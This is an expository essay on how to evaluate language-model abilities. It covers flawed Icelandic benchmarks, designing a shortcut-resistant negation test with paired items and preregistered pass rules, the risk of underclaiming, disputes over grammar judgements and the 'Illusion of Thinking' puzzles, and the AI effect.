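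Test items can also be flawed. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. They found no valid items in the sample from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations. The sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted for Iceland, had no severely flawed items.

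Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both of two Icelandic versions of the same American science questions, yet they differed a good deal in quality. In one, 20 per cent of the sampled items were valid and 37 per cent were severely flawed. In the other, 55 per cent were valid and 7 per cent severely flawed. Even the better version replaced Pasteur's surname with an Icelandic one, in a question about how people benefit from the process that "Louis Guðmundsson" invented to reduce bacteria in milk. In a reading test supposedly translated by people, the correct answer was the country Turkey, but the option used the Icelandic word for the bird.

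The researchers knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and they often disagreed about how serious a flaw was. They did not measure whether the flaws changed the ranking of models. A model can often answer a clumsily worded question, so the ranking may not change. The scores are harder to interpret, because a model with excellent Icelandic may lose marks whenever the answer key is wrong.

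One of their examples shows the risk of creating test items by altering sentences. The designers of a grammar test called ScaLA deleted a word or swapped two neighbouring words to make sentences incorrect, and checked the results only on a sample of Danish. In one Icelandic sentence, from a speech about a fishing bill, they deleted the word for "bill". The sentence was still correct without it, but the answer key listed it as incorrect.

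### Building a test of negation

Suppose a company says that its new model understands negation. This is too vague to test, so the testers first agree with the company on a narrower claim: given a short English passage about what is and is not the case, the model answers yes/no questions on the passage about as reliably as adults fluent in English. This claim is about behaviour and specifies the language, the length of the text and the standard of comparison. The testers also record the model's version and settings and whether it could use tools.

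Next they decide what counts as negation. English has "not", "never", "nobody" and "without", verbs such as "fail", and combinations such as "not all". They leave out understatements like "not bad", because these also require a grasp of implied meaning. Porada's results are a reason not to rely on invented sentences alone, so they will take half of the passages from real timetables, leaflets and emails.

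Testers can organise the items with CheckList, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. It is based on how engineers test software one function at a time. The testers draw a grid with a row for each kind of negation and a column for each of three kinds of check. The first kind uses items so simple that any competent reader should get them right, such as "The ferry is not running. Is the ferry running?" The second makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "ferry" with "cable car". The third makes a change that should alter the answer in a known way, such as removing "not", which should turn "no" into "yes". The grid then shows roughly which kinds of negation and which checks the model fails.

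Then the testers list other ways in which a model could get the right answers. The most obvious is to answer "no" whenever the passage contains "not". This pair guards against it:

The tram is running but the ferry is not. Is the ferry running? (No.)

The ferry is running but the tram is not. Is the ferry running? (Yes.)

The two passages contain exactly the same words and the question is identical, so a model can't tell the answers apart by looking for "not" or by ignoring the passage.

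Suppose that a test has 200 questions, that every passage contains "not", and that a program always answers "no". If 180 of the right answers are "no", the program scores 90 per cent. If the questions instead form 100 pairs like the one above, it gets one answer right in each pair and scores 50 per cent. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, it scores zero. Someone who guesses at random has a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) of getting both right.

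| Scoring | Always "no" | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions, 90% of answers "no" | 90% | 50% |
| Single questions, balanced pairs | 50% | 50% |
| Both answers in a pair right | 0% | 25% |

The company might have advertised the 90 per cent as near-human performance. Balancing the answers removes this advantage, but the program then looks the same as a random guesser. Scoring by pairs shows that it is following a bad rule rather than guessing.

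For the passages from real texts, the testers can use contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020. People who know a test well make small changes to its items, usually so that the right answer changes. Under one of the measures, a model gets credit only if it answers every version correctly. For example, if a leaflet says a medicine is not suitable for children under six, the testers could change "under" to "over" and keep the same question about a four-year-old. Edited sentences may sound slightly unnatural, and a model could pass by recognising them if their right answer were usually the same. "Yes" should therefore be the right answer for about half of the edited versions. A native speaker also has to check each change, as the fishing bill shows.

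### Rival explanations that survive the pairs

Pair scoring does not stop every shortcut. In the sentences about the ferry and the tram, a model could find the noun nearest to "not" and answer "no" if the question is about that noun. It would get both answers right without working out the sentence. The testers therefore add pairs in which the nearest noun is the wrong one:

The ferry, unlike the tram, is not running. Is the ferry running? (No.)

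The tram, unlike the ferry, is not running. Is the ferry running? (Yes.)

The nearest-noun rule gets all the "but" pairs right and all the "unlike" pairs wrong. If there are equal numbers of each, it averages 50 per cent, twice the score of random guessing, which someone might mistake for partial understanding of negation. The testers therefore have to report the scores for the two sets separately.

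A failure also has rival explanations. A model that gets the "unlike" sentences wrong may have trouble with "unlike" rather than with "not". To tell which, the testers include the same sentences without negation, such as "The ferry, unlike the tram, is running". They write all the items themselves and keep them private until the test is over, because a model may have learned published ones during training.

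The yes/no format could distort the results too. Following Campbell and Fiske, the testers add a second method, in which the model lists the running services, and test a second ability, such as tracking the order of events.

| | Yes/no questions | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is the ferry running? | List the services that are running |
| Order of events | Did the ferry leave before the tram? | List the departures in order |

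They give all four tests to a range of models. If the negation scores from yes/no questions agree better with those from free answers than with the scores for order of events, the test seems to measure something specific to negation. The models should be of similar overall strength, because differences in strength can make unrelated scores rise together, just as age does with children's vocabulary and shoe size. This comparison helps validate the test, but it doesn't show whether the company's model has the ability.

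### Setting the standard before looking

The testers need two separate groups of human readers, one to help find bad items and one to provide a baseline for human accuracy. For example, some readers take "All the trams are not running" to mean that no trams are running, while others think that some may be. The testers remove such items before they run the model, so that they can't discard questions because the model got them wrong. The second group then answers the remaining items under the same instructions as the model. The first group's scores would overstate human accuracy, because the testers removed the items on which that group disagreed.

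The simple baselines are random guessing, always answering "no", and the nearest-noun rule. The testers score all three on the final items, in case the editing left an unnoticed imbalance.

Suppose people in the second group get 95 per cent of pairs right on average. The testers decide that 90 per cent is close enough, and write down a rule before they see any of the model's answers. For each kind of sentence, the claim passes if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's score is above 90 per cent, and fails if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes 90 per cent, the result is undecided. They also fix the prompt and the number of runs, so nobody can later report only the best run.

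With invented results, the model gets 198 of 200 "but" pairs right and 178 of 200 "unlike" pairs. Its overall score is 94 per cent, with an interval from about 92 to 96. If the rule applied only to the average, the company could announce a pass. But the score on the "unlike" pairs is 89 per cent, and its standard error is

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 200) ≈ 0.022

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from about 85 to 93 per cent, so the result for these sentences is undecided. The testers would need about 940 pairs to narrow the margin to two points on each side.

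This formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers made 200 pairs by putting different nouns into ten sentence patterns, a model that fails on one pattern will probably get all 20 pairs built from it wrong. The uncertainty is then much larger than the formula gives, and adding new patterns would reduce it more than adding new nouns.

Suppose the model is also right on only 179 of the 200 matching pairs without "not". It does about as badly without negation, so "unlike" is probably causing the errors. The company may then want to say that the model understands negation except in sentences with "unlike", or that the test was unfair. Either may be true, but Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes an interpretation after seeing the results to test the new one on new data. The testers therefore write new sentences that put another noun next to "not" without using "unlike",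 and run the model again.

### What a pass leaves open

If the model passes on every kind of sentence, the testers have ruled out only the rival explanations they thought of. They included the "unlike" pairs because someone thought of the nearest-noun rule, but a capable model may be using a rule that nobody has thought of. Models can also misuse concepts in ways that people do not, so a list of typical human mistakes is not enough to find every rival explanation. Cronbach and Meehl say that a construct is "at best adopted", never proved correct, and this applies to understanding negation as well as to anxiety.

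The result also applies only to the kinds of text that the testers sampled. If a law firm wants to know whether the model will detect that a clause on page 200 of a contract cancels one on page 3, it needs to test the model on a sample of contracts.

A pass also becomes weaker evidence once developers train models on similar items. Cronbach and Meehl discuss this problem using the example of pupils coached for an intelligence test. The pupils' higher scores reflect a real improvement if their schoolwork improves too; otherwise, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Testers would have to check whether a coached model also makes fewer mistakes with "not" in work that looks nothing like the test.

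Some disagreements would remain even if the model never made a mistake. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two people who define "aggressiveness" differently. One means only open attacks on others, while the other also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. Someone who agrees with Searle could likewise accept every score in the negation test and still deny that the model understands the word "not".

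## The opposite mistake of missing abilities that models have

The testers in the negation example, who took care that no model could pass by a trick, also have to make sure that a model that understands negation can pass. Suppose the question is "Is the ferry running?" and the model writes "The ferry is out of service today". The answer is right, but a scoring program that checks only for the word "no" will mark it wrong. If the model gave all its answers this way, it would score zero, and somebody might conclude that it didn't understand "not".

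Underclaiming means asserting that a model has less ability than the evidence supports. Unclear instructions, a limit on answer length or a wrong answer key can cause this mistake. So can comparing a model that had no practice round with people who had one.

### Fair comparisons

Psychologists face this problem with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys without any sign of worry. Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that they may do this because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. When researchers showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at an object that floated in the air than at one that rested on a surface, apparently because they expected the floating object to fall.

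A fair test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure is better evidence about chimpanzees' capacity for language than their failure to speak, because signing doesn't require a vocal tract.

Firestone wants researchers to take the same care with machines. They can give the machine human limitations, give people the machine's limitations, or choose a different task for each. One of his examples is an image-recognition program that labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". The label seems less bizarre given that the program had to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from labels such as "bagel", "starfish" and "crossword puzzle", they agreed with the program more often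 than would be expected by chance.

Some odd failures do not disappear in this way. Nine networks of the time easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. Firestone regards this as a real difference between the networks and people, because there were only two possible answers and poor human eyesight could not explain why people did better.

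Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the argument to language models. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model that fails a test of an ability must lack it. This assumption overlooks, among other things, how much computation the model was allowed. In one of their examples, someone making lamps out of glow sticks and jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. An experimental model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few rounds of internal processing, but favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds, without any training in between.

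They also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a model's method because it differs from how people do the task. A model with a general method for adding is competent at addition even if no person adds that way, whereas one that has memorised a table of sums is not, because it fails on sums outside the table. By this standard, a shortcut is flawed because it fails on other items, not because it differs from human thinking. An unfamiliar method may still produce unfamiliar mistakes, such as potemkins, so testers have to look for those too.

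### Nested sentences

A reader of "The letters that the lawyer who the neighbours trust writes are long" has to match three subjects with three verbs, starting with the innermost pair. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people were better than language models at getting the verbs right in difficult sentences with one clause inside another.

The people in that comparison received instructions, training and feedback, while the models received only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen noticed this and gave models a prompt with a few examples, to roughly match the people's preparation. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human experiment.

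The examples may have taught the models something new, but the training may have taught people something too, so the original comparison was unfair either way. A few examples are far too little to learn English grammar from, so the models must already have known most of what they needed. But someone who uses a model without examples may still get the poorer performance.

### Asking a model about grammar

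In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical. They tested two versions of GPT-3 (davinci-002 and davinci-003) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covered eight features of English, and the researchers put each one to each model ten times. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, with ten people for each feature.

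The models were right 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and answered yes 74.7 per cent of the time. These figures imply that they accepted about 82 per cent of the grammatical sentences and about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. Their answers also varied when a question was repeated, with the less frequent answer appearing in nearly two of every ten repetitions. People were much better at rejecting ungrammatical sentences and did so more consistently. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

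In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024), Hu, Mahowald and colleagues replied that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct tests more than grammar, because the model also has to know what "grammatically correct" means. They turned each sentence into a minimal pair and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely. Hu and colleagues repeated that test with the exact prompt that people had seen, which asked for one of two letters.

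| Method | davinci-002 and davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a free answer | 59% and 56% | Not tested |
| Same prompt as people | Near chance | Better than people |
| Probabilities of minimal pairs | At or near 100% on seven of eight features | Not tested |

The left-hand column is the most informative because the models stay the same and only the method changes. The two GPT-3 models had learned most of these contrasts but could not use them to answer a question about grammar. The success of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is harder to compare with the original study because both the prompt and the models had changed.

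The probabilities gave poor results only on nested clauses, where people scored just 47.1 per cent. The answer key was also open to dispute. It listed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but people accepted it in 43 per cent of judgements. The key counted "themselves" for one person as an error, though some speakers accept it. Dentella and colleagues had attributed people's mistakes partly to tiredness and distraction, but Hu and colleagues think many were genuine differences between speakers.

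Comparing probabilities is also biased, because it lets the model compare two sentences, while people saw one at a time. An experiment by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, which Millière and Rathkopf describe, partly answers this objection. Hu and Frank used pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and either asked the model which sentence was better or compared the sentences' probabilities. Both methods involved two sentences, but comparing probabilities often gave better results.

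Dentella and colleagues anticipated the complaint that the models misunderstood the task. They argued that if critics can reject any human test as unsuitable for models, nobody can refute the claim that models have human-like language. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't apply to Hu and colleagues, who named a particular obstacle, removed it and got a result that could have gone against them. Dentella and colleagues also argued that the models would have displayed an error message if they could not do the task. This is much less convincing, because a program that misunderstands a question may not detect its misunderstanding.

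Their findings are still good evidence that davinci-003 was unsuitable as a proofreader, and the probabilities don't make its answers any less inconsistent. But the probabilities do refute the conclusion that it had failed to learn the rules, at least for most of the features tested.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. They tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

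Accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles tested the ability to write out long lists of moves as much as reasoning. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later corrected some errors in the calculations. The models had to list every move, at about ten tokens each, and their reasoning and answer together could not exceed 64,000 tokens. The last column of the table below shows how often a solver would finish without a mistake if each move had a 99 per cent chance of being right.

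| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically none |

With 13 disks, the list of moves doesn't fit within the limit, so no model could have passed. Shojaee and colleagues removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version of their paper. But the limit cannot explain failures at eight disks. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short even when the full list would fit, and cites one whose answer included a note that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues make the good point in reply that the first wrong move with eight disks came at about move 40. A model that had only cut its answer short would have left a list of correct moves.

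The table also shows that the rate of complete solutions can drop suddenly even if ability doesn't. A solver equally reliable at every move would usually solve the puzzle with five disks but hardly ever with ten. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Its individual moves seem to have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

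The River Crossing puzzle had a more serious fault. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but models got zero for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these items too, but replied that models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

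Lawsen found unclear instructions in a third puzzle, Blocks World. The prompt asked for the shortest way to rearrange some stacks of blocks, which is very hard to find, but the scoring program accepted any valid way. A model that followed the instructions would have spent effort looking for the shortest solution, which earned no extra credit.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, giving it ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so it didn't need to write long answers. It still failed at around eight disks. In River Crossing, the model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Shojaee and colleagues had used for three pairs. It also solved a puzzle with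 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but struggled with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

Solving the puzzle with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because it takes almost no planning. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across a pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The result shows that a long solution can be easier than a short one, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

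Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a teacher testing integration by hand learns nothing from a student who uses software. The objection is reasonable for claims about what a model can do unaided. But they didn't test people, many of whom would also lose their place in 255 moves without pencil and paper. A test of whether a product can solve the puzzle should let it run a program.

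A different experiment suggests that this weakness persists. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave models the first part of a hidden formula and a set of examples, and asked for the next term. To find it, a model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that contribution. Accuracy collapsed as the formulas grew, in leading models as well as small ones, unless the models could write and run code. The length of the answer can't explain the collapse, because the answer stays short while the work grows with the number of known terms.

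The experiments therefore support the finding that models are unreliable at long exact calculations without tools. This is narrower than Apple's finding, and it doesn't show that the models cannot reason.

### Old failures and current systems

The term "underclaiming" comes from Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), which expressed concern about how his colleagues cited negative results. One example was a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to paragraphs. The best system they studied scored 39 on the altered paragraphs. BERT scored 64 a year later and XLNet scored 69 in 2019, yet researchers went on citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

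Research on a model's weaknesses usually appears well after the model does. Bowman randomly sampled ten such papers from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019 and five studied only BERT. BERT did slightly worse than chance on SuperGLUE's Winograd problems, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96 per cent. A reader who compared the latest successes with the latest published failures would be looking at different generations of models.

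He also warns about tests built from questions that a system got wrong. That system scores zero on such a test by design, and similar systems will do badly too. One could build the same kind of test for a careful person, using the questions on which that person sometimes disagrees with the majority about the right answer. Burkert and colleagues' test of grammatical errors has a milder version of this problem.

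Bowman thinks it can backfire when researchers stress the limits of a harmful system in the hope of discouraging its use. A company that sees its software sort job applications well has little reason to believe a researcher who says the software understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's correct warning that it is biased against women. Understating what systems can do also leaves people less prepared for what more capable ones will do.

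Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't ask the same of successes, because developers try to preserve successes in the next model and fix failures. An old failure is a good reason to test a new model, but the new model may pass.

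Evidence that models lack an ability can quickly go out of date, as it has in mathematics. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred from mistakes on primary-school problems that models could not reason logically. In 2026 OpenAI reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite it as a sign that reasoning models can solve problems unlike those in their training data. The mistakes found in 2024 don't show what such a system can do in mathematics.

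A proof about fluids doesn't show whether a model understands what people mean in conversation. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" normally suggests that there will be no money otherwise, though logically the speaker could still pay. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there in any case. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models with 313 people on such sentences in four languages. People drew the extra inferences in all four. Many models were good at the literal logic but drew these inferences much less reliably, and models trained for reasoning had no advantage.

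This test also needs a check for fairness. In one item, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if he is, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether, "based on what Mary says", there is pizza. "I can't tell" is marked wrong, though it is a sensible answer if one reads the question as a logic exercise. People saw the same wording, so the difference between them and the models is real, but it may partly reflect how each interpreted the question. Asking whether John's hungry friend should look in the oven might give a different result. There are also newer versions of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

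### The AI effect

Critics who turn to conversation after a model succeeds at mathematics may seem to be changing their standard, as people have often done. Many regarded chess as a sign of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when critics objected that it had won by brute force. This habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it is called the AI effect.

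It is sometimes right to raise the standard for intelligence after a machine meets it. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or read a newspaper, so its victory was good evidence that playing chess doesn't require general intelligence. People who had thought it did were correcting a mistake about chess when they raised the standard. But it would have been an evasion to say that Deep Blue did not really play chess well, on the grounds that it searched far more moves than a person could. It won the games, and its method worked against opponents it had never faced.

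A critic who rejects an old test should be able to show how a system could pass it without the ability. Niven and Kao did this when they reversed the claims in an argument test and BERT's score fell to chance. The fact that a machine has passed is not by itself a reason to think worse of the test. An objection is also more credible if it was made before a machine passed. Hofstadter warned about the Winograd schema challenge eight years before a system scored 90 per cent, so he can't have invented the objection to dismiss the score.

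The new standard should also be one that people meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. If errors on nested clauses show that a model doesn't know English, they show the same about the native speakers who scored 47.1 per cent.

Asking a model about pizza after it has produced a mathematical proof passes these checks. People do draw the inference, and the claim that a model understands a remark was always separate from the claim that it can prove a theorem. But someone who said in 2024 that models could not reason, and who now says that solving the Navier–Stokes problem takes no reasoning, has to explain why the mathematicians who spent decades trying to solve it did need to reason.
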